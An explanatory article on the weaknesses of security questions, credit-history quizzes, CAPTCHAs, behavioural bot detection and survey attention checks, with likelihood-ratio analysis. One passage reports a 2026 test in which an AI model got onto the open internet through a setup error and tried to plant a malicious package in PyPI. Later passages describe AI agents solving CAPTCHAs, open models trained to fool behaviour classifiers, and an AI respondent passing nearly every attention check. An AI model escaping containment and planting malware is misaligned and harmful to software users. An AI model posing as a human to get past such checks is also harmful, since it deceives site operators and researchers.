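In 2008 the four most popular webmail providers, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, all relied on security questions to reset passwords. An email account is valuable to steal because many other websites send password resets to it. That year an intruder took over the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president, by finding the answers to her security questions online.

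Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the questions that the four providers were using. They asked 130 participants to answer the questions and then had the participants' acquaintances try to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17% of the answers correctly. According to the trade magazine CIO, trusted partners guessed 28% correctly on the questions for Microsoft's Hotmail.

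The researchers also tried the answers that other participants had given most often, without using any information about the individual, and guessed 13% of answers within five attempts. That figure is probably too high for the general public, because the participants lived in much the same area and so had similar favourite teams and towns.

The owners themselves forgot 20% of their answers within six months. If 80% of owners and 17% of untrusted acquaintances can answer a question, the likelihood ratio is about 4.7, and for trusted partners it is about 2.9. These ratios are too low when a single false acceptance can give someone access to a person's entire correspondence.

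Letting users write their own questions did not solve the problem. CIO reports that a stranger could still guess 15% of those answers in five attempts. Schechter and his co-authors suggested dropping any question for which the five most popular answers made up more than 10% of responses. They recognized that this would have limited effect, because users tend not to choose questions with hard-to-guess answers, and tend to forget the answers when they do.

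*What's in a Name?* (Bonneau, 2010), a slide deck by the Cambridge computer scientist Joseph Bonneau, distinguishes two kinds of impostor. The first targets a particular person and can look them up. An earlier study cited in the deck found 30% of people's mothers' maiden names in marriage and birth records. The second tries the most common answers on many accounts, no matter whose they are. An obscure fact about a well-documented person may stop the second impostor but not the first, while an opinion, such as a favourite food, may stop the first but not the second.

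### Google's account-recovery data

*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) analysed the security questions that Google's users had set up and millions of attempts to recover accounts with them. The data set contained hundreds of millions of answers, according to *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), a summary on Google's security blog.

Some answers were common enough to guess easily. Pizza was the most popular favourite food among English speakers, and guessing it would have been right for 19.7% of them. Ten guesses would have found the birthplace of 39% of Korean-speaking users and the name of the first teacher of 24% of Arabic-speaking users. The same question can be much easier to guess in a country where many people were born in a few very large cities or share a few common names.

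The researchers were surprised to find the answers even more predictable than the real distribution of surnames would suggest. One cause was that people lied. Many users gave identical answers to questions that should have a different answer for everyone, such as a phone number or a frequent-flyer number. In a survey, 37% of those who admitted to giving false answers did so to make them harder to guess, according to the paper's abstract. (The blog post gives 37% as the share of all users who lie, apparently a looser reading of the same result.) But the false answers resembled one another, so on the whole they made guessing easier.

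About 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not give their answer when they needed it, whereas over 80% succeeded with a code sent by text message. This was the bigger surprise, because security questions had usually been defended as weak but reliable. People remembered only 22% of their library card numbers and 9% of their frequent-flyer numbers, which would have been among the safest answers. Some answers also change over time. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that 74% of attempts to recall a favourite food succeeded after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. Meanwhile, a common answer such as pizza is no harder to guess. If those recall rates hold for the English speakers, the likelihood ratio against a single guess falls from about 3.8 after a month to 2.4 after a year.

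Asking two questions instead of one seems an obvious remedy. Bursztein and Caron calculated the effect of asking the two that are easiest to remember, though Google never asked more than one. The table gives their figures and the likelihood ratios derived from them.

| Question | Owners who recall the answer | Impostors who guess it in ten attempts | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% | 11 |
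| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% | 5 |
| Both together | 59% | 1% | 59 |

The ratio improves greatly, but two owners in five can no longer get back into their own accounts. The picture test for adulthood had the same problem, since its ratio was excellent but it locked out most adults. The 1% is also too low for some impostors. Multiplying 6.9% by 14.6% is right for someone guessing blindly, but a cousin who knows the father's middle name very likely knows the city too.

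The Google team concluded that it is "next to impossible" to find questions that are both secure and memorable. By then Google used security questions only when a text message or a backup email address did not work, and never as the sole proof that someone owned an account.

### The Get Transcript breach

Credit-history questions should have avoided much of this, because a past lender is harder to guess than a favourite food and applicants only have to recognise the right answer in a list. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), relied on them when it launched Get Transcript in January 2014. The service let taxpayers view and download their past returns and income records. The IRS had rated the risk of someone impersonating a taxpayer on the service as low.

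Users first entered an email address and received a confirmation code, which showed only that they could read mail sent to the address they had supplied. They then entered five pieces of personal information and finally answered questions administered by a credit bureau. The public version of *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, replaces the five pieces of information and the sample questions with asterisks.

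On 14 May 2015 IRS security staff noticed many undeliverable confirmation emails. They traced them to a group of suspicious internet domains, and a week later the IRS took the service down. In that first group, impostors tried to open 224,688 accounts. They got through the personal-information step for 151,943 of these (68%), and then answered the credit-history questions correctly for 124,870 (82% of those that reached the questions).

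The IRS widened its search that summer and raised the count. In 2016 the auditors searched the system's logs and found many more accounts that the agency had missed.

| Who found the accounts | Accounts targeted | Accounts opened | Share opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRS, May 2015 | 224,688 | 124,870 | 56% |
| IRS, August 2015 | about 390,000 | about 220,000 | 56% |
| TIGTA, May 2016 | 620,931 | 355,262 | 57% |

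By September 2016, an estimated 724,000 accounts had a possible intrusion, according to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016). Some of these may not have been intrusions, because one warning sign was a single email address used for several accounts, and families and tax preparers sometimes share one.

The same audit reports that the IRS estimated about 22% of legitimate taxpayers failed to get through the process. Few owners of a knowledge test publish this failure rate. If 78% of legitimate taxpayers and 56% of impostors passed, the likelihood ratio of the entire gate was about 1.4.

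The ratio was probably lower still for the questions alone. Anyone who got through the whole process must have answered the questions correctly, so at least 78% of the taxpayers who reached them passed. The impostors' pass rate was 82%, so the ratio was between about 0.95 and 1.2, depending on how many taxpayers had already failed at the first step. The IRS could therefore learn almost nothing about who was typing from a correct set of answers about someone's loans and addresses. These figures are rough because they compare an estimate for taxpayers with a count of impostors whom the IRS caught partly because of their clumsy email addresses. Impostors who hid better might have passed more or less often.

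Both steps tested whether the applicant had the taxpayer's personal data, so an impostor with enough stolen data to pass the first was likely to have enough for the second. The IRS concluded that the intruders had already obtained private information elsewhere, which let them answer questions that typically only the taxpayer could.

Repeated attempts also helped, as they had with *Leisure Suit Larry*. The auditors found that in July 2014, ten months before anyone noticed the breach, one user tried 902 times within 24 hours and eventually got through. The system logged these attempts, but nobody was reviewing the logs properly.

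The intruders wanted the transcripts because a false tax return that resembles the victim's real one is harder to detect. The Tax Adviser reported in 2015 that the IRS initially estimated it had paid about $39 million in refunds on some 13,000 questionable returns. By September 2016, the IRS had identified about 252,400 potentially fraudulent returns linked to the breach. It had stopped $1.55 billion in refunds and paid out $490 million.

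Most people who used Get Transcript were honest. The IRS delivered 23 million transcripts between October 2014 and mid-April 2015 alone, so impostors were probably a small share of everyone admitted, but the damage depended on how many got in.

### What a leak does to the odds

A data breach changes the test for impostors and leaves it as it was for owners. Suppose a fraction *s* of impostors hold the records from which the questions come and always pass, while the rest guess and pass with a small probability *g*. The impostors' overall pass rate is then

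f = s + (1 − s)·g

If a quiz has four questions with five options each and requires every answer to be right, *g* is again 1 in 625. If owners recall each fact nine times in ten, they pass 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the ratio falls.

| Impostors who hold the records | Impostors who pass | Owners who pass | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
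| None | 0.16% | 66% | about 410 |
| 10% | 10% | 66% | 6.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 66% | 1.3 |
| 82% | 82% | 66% | 0.8 |

The test works very well when no impostor has the borrower's records. It loses most of its value once one impostor in ten has them, and when about two-thirds do, a pass gives no information about who is answering. Beyond that point, impostors are more likely to pass than real borrowers, because a thief with the records can look up the date of an old car loan, while the borrower has to remember it.

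Harder questions make the problem worse because they lower the pass rates of owners and guessers but not of someone reading the answers from the owner's file. A leaked list of past addresses is still correct ten years later, when the person who lived at them may have forgotten a house number.

In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed data breaches affecting about 22.1 million people. Two years later Equifax, one of the three companies that write the credit-history questions, lost the personal data of at least 145.5 million. The intruders took names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses, not whole credit files, but some of the questions are about past addresses.

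### The official response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the technical standards for federal computer systems, turned against both kinds of question in 2017. It withdrew security questions as a login method because the answers are often "private but not secret", in the words of its *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*. People also reuse answers across sites, so a breach at one exposes the others. Websites often have to store the answers in readable form because users misremember the wording, for example typing "Central High" one year and "Central High School" the next. A site can scramble a password irreversibly because it can demand an exact match. NIST's *Change Log* describes security questions as special cases of "(often very weak) passwords".

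The 2017 guidance effectively prohibited federal agencies from using credit-history questions for sensitive services. NIST explained that attackers could easily discover many of the answers and that each question had few possible answers. It also said the method was prone to error and frustrating for users because human memory is limited. In 2019, PYMNTS quoted David Temoshok of NIST as calling the underlying information "pretty much publicly available".

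Agencies were slow to follow. GAO reviewed six of them in 2019 and found that only two, the IRS and the General Services Administration, had dropped the questions altogether. The IRS had relaunched Get Transcript in June 2016 with stronger checks. It now sent a code to the taxpayer's postal address or to a phone number that phone company records tied to the taxpayer. The General Services Administration's Login.gov service checks a photographed identity card. The Department of Veterans Affairs had alternatives but still used the questions for some people. The Social Security Administration and the Postal Service meant to cut back but had no specific plans.

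The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which used the questions on the health insurance site Healthcare.gov, had no plans to stop. Its parent department rejected GAO's recommendation, saying the alternatives were not feasible for the people it served. That objection has some merit. Other officials also cited cost and applicants who have no mobile phone to verify their identity. The IRS expected its stronger checks to turn away a higher share of taxpayers than the 22% who had failed before. GAO replied that a variety of methods existed and that people would remain at greater risk of fraud until the agencies changed.

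The critics could not offer an online method that worked for everyone. Get Transcript had a good fallback, because a taxpayer who failed the quiz could still have a transcript mailed to the address the IRS held. People who were wrongly rejected waited a few days longer but did not lose access to the service.

The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, bars organisations that follow it from using knowledge-based authentication to verify identity at any level of assurance, however sensitive the service. They can instead send a confirmation code, have the applicant log in to an existing account such as a bank's, make a tiny deposit and ask for the amount, or compare a face with the picture on a document. The applicant still has to know the code or the deposit amount, but the organisation creates a new one each time and sends it somewhere only the right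 person should be able to look. In a companion volume, NIST also forbids websites to prompt users for information such as a first pet's name when they choose a password.

### Where such questions survive

NIST still allows an identity service to use knowledge questions in its fraud-management programme, as an extra warning sign on top of a proper check. A wrong answer might prompt a closer look, but a right one would not open the account. Bonneau and colleagues had similarly concluded that security questions keep some use in combination with other signals.

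The guidelines are mandatory for federal agencies and the services that verify identities for them. A private bank, insurer or phone company can still ask for a mother's maiden name in 2026 unless another rule forbids it. It is unclear how many do. GAO's list is seven years old and covers six agencies, and in 2019 Temoshok still saw the questions used for both logging in and proving identity.

The FTC moved the other way, adding knowledge questions to its children's privacy rule three months before NIST published its ban.

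## CAPTCHA as a test of being human

Credit-history quizzes are meant to identify one particular person, while a CAPTCHA is meant only to tell people from programs. The insiders are all human beings, and the outsiders are bots, programs that open accounts, post spam or copy pages far faster than anyone could by hand. The website can't ask about anything personal, so it tests an ability, usually eyesight. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as intelligent if a judge could not tell its answers from a person's, though in a CAPTCHA the judge is also a computer.

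### Security that rests on an unsolved problem

The computer scientist Moni Naor sketched the idea behind CAPTCHAs in an unpublished manuscript. The search engine AltaVista then built the first working system, which made people read slightly distorted characters before they could register a web page. Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco date the manuscript to 1997 and AltaVista's patent to 1998.

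*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass but current programs can't. One of its examples was a November 1999 online poll that asked for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Bots were also opening thousands of free email accounts a minute at Yahoo, which adopted one of the group's designs.

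Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a CAPTCHA, because the human brain passes it and is, from a mechanistic point of view, a program. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Many encryption schemes are secure only if nobody can quickly factor very large numbers, and cryptographers state that assumption openly so that others can attack it. Von Ahn's group assumed that no program could solve a particular problem in artificial intelligence (AI), such as reading distorted words.

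They define a test as an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it more than a fraction β of the time, and if anyone could turn a program that passes more than a fraction η of the time into a solution to an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. As long as that problem stays unsolved, η is the maximum pass rate for programs. With β at 90% and η at 10%, the likelihood ratio would be at least 9 for people in the share α.

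The group saw this as a win-win, because either the test keeps working or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They noted that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. That mattered less than it would for encryption, which may have to protect a secret for decades. A CAPTCHA only has to work for the short time a visitor takes to answer, and the website can switch to a different problem later.

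They also required the design to be public, so that only the random choices behind each puzzle stay secret. A test that drew on a hidden book of questions would not count, because someone who got hold of the book could pass it without advancing AI at all. (Sierra's fixed quiz for *Leisure Suit Larry* had exactly this weakness.)

Repeating a test widens the gap between people and programs. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. With enough rounds and a suitable pass mark, a website can make wrongly rejecting people and wrongly admitting programs as rare as it likes. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/(β − η)², where β is the pass rate for people and η is the pass rate for programs. If programs improve from 10% to 82% while people stay at 90%, the gap shrinks from 80 points to 8 and the website needs about a hundred times as many rounds.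 Once programs do better than people, repeating the test increases the programs' advantage.

### From warped letters to risk scores

Distorted text was the first type of CAPTCHA and the one used longest. It annoyed people, and programs learned to read it. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a Google research paper that proposed having visitors describe short videos instead, cites reports that programs solved Microsoft's Hotmail CAPTCHAs up to 60% of the time. By 2014 the best software read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy.

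Websites then moved to grids of photographs and asked visitors to pick every square that contained, say, a traffic light. The test relied on programs being poor at recognising objects in varied scenes.

Google's reCAPTCHA service next offered a checkbox. The visitor ticks it, the service analyses how the visitor behaves, and only visitors who look suspicious have to solve a picture puzzle. Some later versions show the visitor nothing and give the website a score for how likely the visitor is to be a bot.

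In interactive puzzles, the visitor completes a task, such as sliding a jigsaw piece into its gap or turning a picture of an animal upright. These tasks require recognition, some reasoning and a steady hand, and the website can also check the movement for signs of a machine.

All of these kinds of CAPTCHA are still in use. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, visited 200 of the most popular websites by hand and tried to open accounts. They found reCAPTCHA on 68, sliders on 14, distorted text on another 14 and small games on nine.

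### How people and software score

The same team ran the largest recent study of how people perform on CAPTCHAs. They recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person solved ten puzzles, 14,000 in total, from services that websites were using at the time. In the main part of the study, which had 1,000 people, half knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs, and the other half thought they were testing account-creation forms. The second group took 27% longer on average, so studies that only ask people to solve puzzles probably underestimate how long CAPTCHAs take in ordinary use.

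The table compares their results with those of the best software they could find. The software figures come from earlier papers by other teams, who attacked their own samples of puzzles, in some cases years before, so people and programs did not take the same test. The last column gives the likelihood ratios calculated from the two accuracies.

| Kind of CAPTCHA | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Software's time (seconds) | Software's accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
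| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% | 0.5–0.84 |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% | 0.71–0.85 |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% | 0.95 |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 15 | 98% | 0.72–0.83 |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | unknown | 5.3 | 96% | unknown |

Every known ratio is below 1. Against this software, passing would be weak evidence that the visitor is a machine.

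For distorted text, the figure for people measures agreement, because Searles and colleagues had no answer key. They gave each image to three people and checked how often they typed the same thing. Agreement was 65% overall, ranging from 50% to 84% depending on the version. Ignoring capital letters raises the overall figure to 85%, which would put the ratio at about 0.85. The checkbox figure matches the share of people Google let through without a picture puzzle, so it depends more on whether Google found them suspicious than on their skill.

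The software column also describes the strongest known attack, and most websites presumably face a mixture of strong and weak bots. Suppose that a tenth of the bots have a solver that passes 98% of the time and the rest always fail. The bots' overall pass rate is then 9.8%, and if 81% of people pass, people pass about 8 times as often as bots. That ratio drops to 1.7 if half the bots have the solver, and to 0.83 if all of them do. These proportions are invented, but they show how the same CAPTCHA can work well on a hobby blog that attracts only crude scripts and do very little on a site that sells concert tickets.

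An honest visitor who fails can usually try again, so a false rejection mostly wastes time, but some people leave instead. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though the researchers were paying them. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA in real use, found that 40% of participants called the picture version annoying, while fewer than 10% said the same of the checkbox version.

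Three researchers at ETH Zurich solved all of the puzzles in Google's picture grids with an image-recognition program (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*). They put earlier attempts at 68% to 71%, which is lower than the 85% that Searles and colleagues took from the literature, so results evidently depend a good deal on how each team counts. Their program needed about as many puzzles as a person did before the service let it through. They also found evidence that the service relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, in which case the pictures were only part of the test.

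### AI agents and CAPTCHAs in 2026

The ETH Zurich program could only solve CAPTCHAs. Since then, AI companies have released general models, usually called agents, that can look at a screen, move a pointer and work through a website. Their makers did not build them to solve CAPTCHAs, but much of what a CAPTCHA tests is ordinary use of a web page.

These agents do very well on many older kinds of puzzle. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models from late 2025 always solved one kind, in which the visitor picks out an animal, and solved 80% to 90% of puzzles based on bingo. The team then designed 27 new kinds. People solved these 98.8% of the time, and the best model solved them 5.9% of the time.

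Part of that gap comes from how the team chose the puzzles. It kept a new kind only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample. Models from other companies did just as badly, which is better evidence that the weakness was general at the time. But the 5.9% applies to a handful of models current in January 2026, on puzzles selected for being hard for a model of that generation.

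*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten common kinds of puzzle in gradually more realistic settings. The first condition used clean pages. The next added clutter and misleading buttons, and the one after that made the puzzles themselves harder. The last condition also accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags could plausibly have produced it. The table gives the average success rates for the three best models and the weakest.

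| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Qwen-Max | 9% | 9% | 0% | 3% |

Not every kind of puzzle has a harder version or a process check, so the columns cover slightly different sets. On the eight kinds that have the check, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% without it and 24% with it, so the different sets don't explain the drop. Song and colleagues conclude that agents are still brittle. They compared models only with one another, not with people, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from their results or tell how many human visitors the process check would turn away.

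In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, two of them CAPTCHAs, to 97 people and to three models that each did the whole set 50 times. On the CAPTCHAs, there was no statistically detectable difference between the models' scores and the people's, but the models differed from the people in the order in which they clicked the tiles, how they moved between rows and columns, and how often they picked too many tiles.

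The two results are consistent. The CAPTCHAs in the second study were grids of pictures, and on the most similar puzzles in the first study GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 98% on a clean page. The models lost most of their points on other puzzles, such as clicking icons in the right order, where the best model scored 56%. The drop under the process check also matches what Rmus and colleagues measured, because in both cases the models reached the right answer in a way that did not look human. A website that checks only the answer to a picture grid would therefore admit the models at about the human rate, while one that also checks how they reached the answer could stop many of them.

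Models have improved since those tests. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) reports that three commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved between 49% and 69% of 4,000 puzzles on one attempt, while two human annotators solved 94%. The likelihood ratio against the best of the three models is therefore about 1.4. Training a small model with openly available weights on thousands of similar puzzles raised its success rate from 11% to about 71%, above the much larger commercial models. Before training, most of its failures came from never submitting an answer. Zhang and colleagues want to use CAPTCHAs to train agents that use computers in general, an aim similar to that of von Ahn and colleagues.

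Heavily defended puzzles are still hard. The October 2026 paper *DarkKnight* found that Claude Opus 5 solved fewer than half of the CAPTCHAs from dark-web sites.

In a case from September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the record of a security test in which one of its strongest models, Mythos 5, got onto the open internet because of a mistake in the setup. The model tried to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public index of Python software, but the sign-up page for the account it needed had a CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same pictures repeatedly until the puzzle expired. The CAPTCHA took up most of the model's recorded reasoning, hundreds of pages in a transcript of 1,022, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*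 (Сизов, 2026). The package still ended up in the public index.

A bot that passes a CAPTCHA 24% of the time and can retry freely has a 75% chance of getting in within five attempts, if the attempts are independent. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% pass rate for bots is a critical failure and that websites need a rate close to zero. Websites can limit the number of attempts, but this also affects people who need several.

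Some of the protection CAPTCHAs provide may come from AI agents refusing to attempt them. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, reports that many agents refuse, though most could easily solve the puzzles when they did try. Refusal depends on how the model's maker trained it, and it does nothing against a model trained to solve CAPTCHAs.

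### Paying people to pass

Even a CAPTCHA that no program could solve would let some bots in, because their operators can send the puzzles to people. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS “in the Wild”*, describe sweatshop-like operations that pay people very little to solve CAPTCHAs as they come up. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) tested commercial solving services and found success rates that reached 90% in most cases. From its speed and prices, at least one service seems to have used no people, and it still passed most kinds of CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time.

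When a bot uses a paid human solver, the test correctly identifies the solver as human, but the bot gets to use the answer. Improving the puzzle can't help, because a hired person can solve anything an ordinary visitor can. The site owner wants to admit something closer to people acting for themselves and at a human pace, which the 2003 definition does not mention.

Defenders of CAPTCHA reply that it works by raising costs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls its premise "economic rather than cryptographic", since the task is meant to be easy for a person to do once but expensive to do a million times. If a spammer pays a fifth of a cent for each solved puzzle, a million accounts cost $2,000. The spammer loses money if each account earns a tenth of a cent, but profits if each earns a dollar. On this view, a 100% pass rate for hired solvers is tolerable as long as solving the puzzles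 costs more than the access is worth.

The argument is sound for bulk abuse such as comment spam, and it is probably why websites have kept CAPTCHAs so long after programs learned to read. It is much weaker where a single entry is valuable, as in the PyPI case, where one account was enough. Searles and Tsudik conclude that websites should drop all current kinds of CAPTCHA for purposes such as account creation and the sale of scarce things like tickets.

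The cost to attackers also depends on the state of AI. Liu and colleagues spent $3,122 running GPT-5.2 at its highest setting on their new puzzles. Models that reason at length needed 16 to 77 minutes for a single complex puzzle, while people took 31 seconds on average. They call this ruinous for an attacker. A small specialised model like Zhang and colleagues' would presumably be far cheaper to run, at least on the kinds of puzzle it was trained on.

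CAPTCHAs also take time from honest visitors. If a million of them each spend 20 seconds on a picture puzzle, they lose about 5,600 hours in total.

### People who cannot pass

The founding definition allows for some exclusion, since it requires only that a share α of people can pass. Von Ahn and colleagues gave the example of colour-blind people, who might do badly on a test that relies on colour. A blind visitor cannot pass a picture grid that has no alternative, however many times they try. The false rejections in the averages above come mostly from people who can see the puzzle and sometimes get it wrong, so the averages almost completely hide people who can never pass.

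The traditional alternative is a recording of spoken characters. In an older study that Searles and colleagues cite, people took 28 seconds on average to solve an audio CAPTCHA and about 10 to solve one with distorted text. Searles and colleagues did not test audio puzzles because they had not come across any while trying to open accounts on 200 popular websites. An audio version also gives programs a second way in, so a website has to make both versions equally hard for programs to solve.

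Age matters too, though less. Solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old needs about four and a half seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

As programs get better at interpreting images, designers have moved towards puzzles that involve dragging, timing and following movement, which add obstacles for people with tremors or poor coordination. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled users more and say their design needs further work on this. In a small study, they tested whether people in general could solve the puzzles.

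A disabled person who cannot use a mouse may also want an AI agent to fill in a form for them. The agent is technically a bot, but its user is the kind of visitor the website means to admit.

### Judging behaviour instead of answers

Because agents now match people's answers on some puzzles, several companies judge visitors by their behavior instead. The evidence that this can work is fairly good for now. Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier on details of how people and models did their 30 tasks. Given one person and one model, it rated the person as more human 88% of the time, averaged over the tasks on which both scored equally well. A classifier that saw only the scores did so 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

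*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) compared mouse movements from a public dataset of more than 14,000 human CAPTCHA sessions with those from real sessions by AI agents, and its detector identified all of the agents. The human sessions came from a separate recording project, so some of the difference between the human and agent sessions may come from how they were recorded.

The people making the strongest claims also have the largest commercial interest. Three of the four researchers behind the study with 30 tasks work for a company called Proof of Human, and Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, which summarises the study, describes Proof of Human as the login product that they are building. Their own experiments also show the limits of the method. In a version with three tasks, the classifier mistook ordinary commercial models for humans in at most 20% of runs.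 When the researchers trained open models to match the human statistics that the classifier used, the rate rose to 66% on average and to 90.5% for the largest model. It fell to 39% when the classifier used other features of the same task, and to 20% on a different task. The company interprets this as evidence that the method is robust, provided that the attacker does not know what the detector measures.

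Services that score behaviour keep their methods secret, but a CAPTCHA was supposed to stay secure even with its design in the open. The P in the name stands for "public", and Searles and Tsudik call the name a misnomer partly because of this secrecy. It also makes it difficult for outsiders to check whom these services reject.

Published comparisons of bot detection systems rarely report how often the systems flag real people. Roundtable tested five invisible detection systems against bots doing tasks that included an online survey. Each system caught between 33% and 87% of 150 bot sessions, and Roundtable's own product caught the most. The company did not measure how often any of them flagged a real person, so the results can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, and a system that flagged everybody would have scored 100%.

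People who behave unusually are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Someone who navigates a page with a keyboard or a screen reader leaves no normal mouse track. Rmus and colleagues based their idea of human behaviour on fewer than a hundred people from one recruitment site, and they say it describes that sample, not people in general. Scores based on cookies and browsing history may also count against people who guard their privacy. Searles and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that users of Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, get more CAPTCHAs and harder ones.

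### Credentials for people and for bots

Another approach is to replace the test with a credential. In a proof-of-personhood scheme, an issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example by looking at a passport or scanning part of the body, and then gives them a digital credential. Cryptography can let the holder prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one, so the website learns that a person is behind the account but not who. The website can also refuse to open a second account for the same credential. No CAPTCHA can do this, and it would hinder the operators of bulk accounts far more than a puzzle does. An ordinary identity check, like those some AI companies now require for their most sensitive features, does establish who the person is.

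The likelihood ratio of such a credential would depend on enrolment and on what happens afterwards. People can sell their credentials, much as they now solve puzzles for money. They can also lend them or have them stolen. The limit of one per person makes selling more serious, because the seller is left without a credential, but somebody poor enough may still sell. A holder can also give the credential to an AI agent, and the website would then receive a valid proof of personhood from a program.

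Enrolment would shut out people without documents, just as British 16- and 17-year-olds without photo ID are shut out. Body scans carry a further risk, because people cannot change their eyes if the issuer's records leak. Issuers could also refuse credentials, which would give them some control over who may take part in online life. Several competing issuers would weaken that control, but a person might then collect a credential from each.

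Honest software can more simply identify itself. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, has agents sign their requests cryptographically, so that a website can recognise whose agent is calling and decide whether to admit it. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) reverses the test for services that want only agents as users, with a timed task that AI agents can finish but people are too slow for. A signature system does not expose a bot that leaves its request unsigned and poses as a person, so the website still needs some way to check unsigned visitors.

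## Surveys and job tests answered with AI

A survey answer or test score is useful to a pollster or employer only if it reflects the person who submitted it. A CAPTCHA is meant to show only that a person is present, so passing one is not enough. An AI model can spoil the result by answering in someone's place or by supplying answers that a real person copies.

### Attention checks and trap questions

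Many pollsters and academics recruit through online panels, which pay people small sums to fill in questionnaires. These researchers want respondents who read the questions and answer truthfully. Traditionally, they have had to screen out people who click through at random for the money and simple bots that do the same.

Researchers screen survey respondents with attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading carefully should get right. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a 2026 psychology study, participants had to type a highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same odd capitals. The researchers dropped the 69 of 509 participants who got it wrong or left it blank. Some of them were presumably careful people who made a mistake.

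Researchers can also ask about things that almost nobody has done. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tried these trap questions on 11,114 American adults for the Pew Research Center. He asked whether they used a made-up social network called Fizzypress, had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a rare class of icebreaker. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one. Removing these respondents cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions, a habit of people trying to qualify for paid surveys, from 7% to 1%. Mercer could not count how many honest people he removed, and he warns that many attention checks confuse genuine respondents while missing most bogus ones.

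He also tried asking people for their names and addresses and checking them against a national voter file. This removed 64% of the sample and made the data worse, with the share of habitual yes-sayers rising to 12%. Honest people often declined to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, used a question like the original *shibboleth* to study workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers had a history of poor answers, and other researchers had suspected them of being bots. His team showed them pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, 96%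 gave the Indian name, so they were people, probably in India. The question probably worked because it didn't look like a test.

### Westwood's AI respondent

Attention checks rest on the assumption that only a human gives coherent answers. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested that assumption in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), using an AI respondent based on OpenAI's o4-mini model. He took 20 attention checks from published papers and ran each one 300 times, with the model playing a different invented American each time. The model failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no mistakes on 18 of the 20 checks. On trap questions, it never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president.

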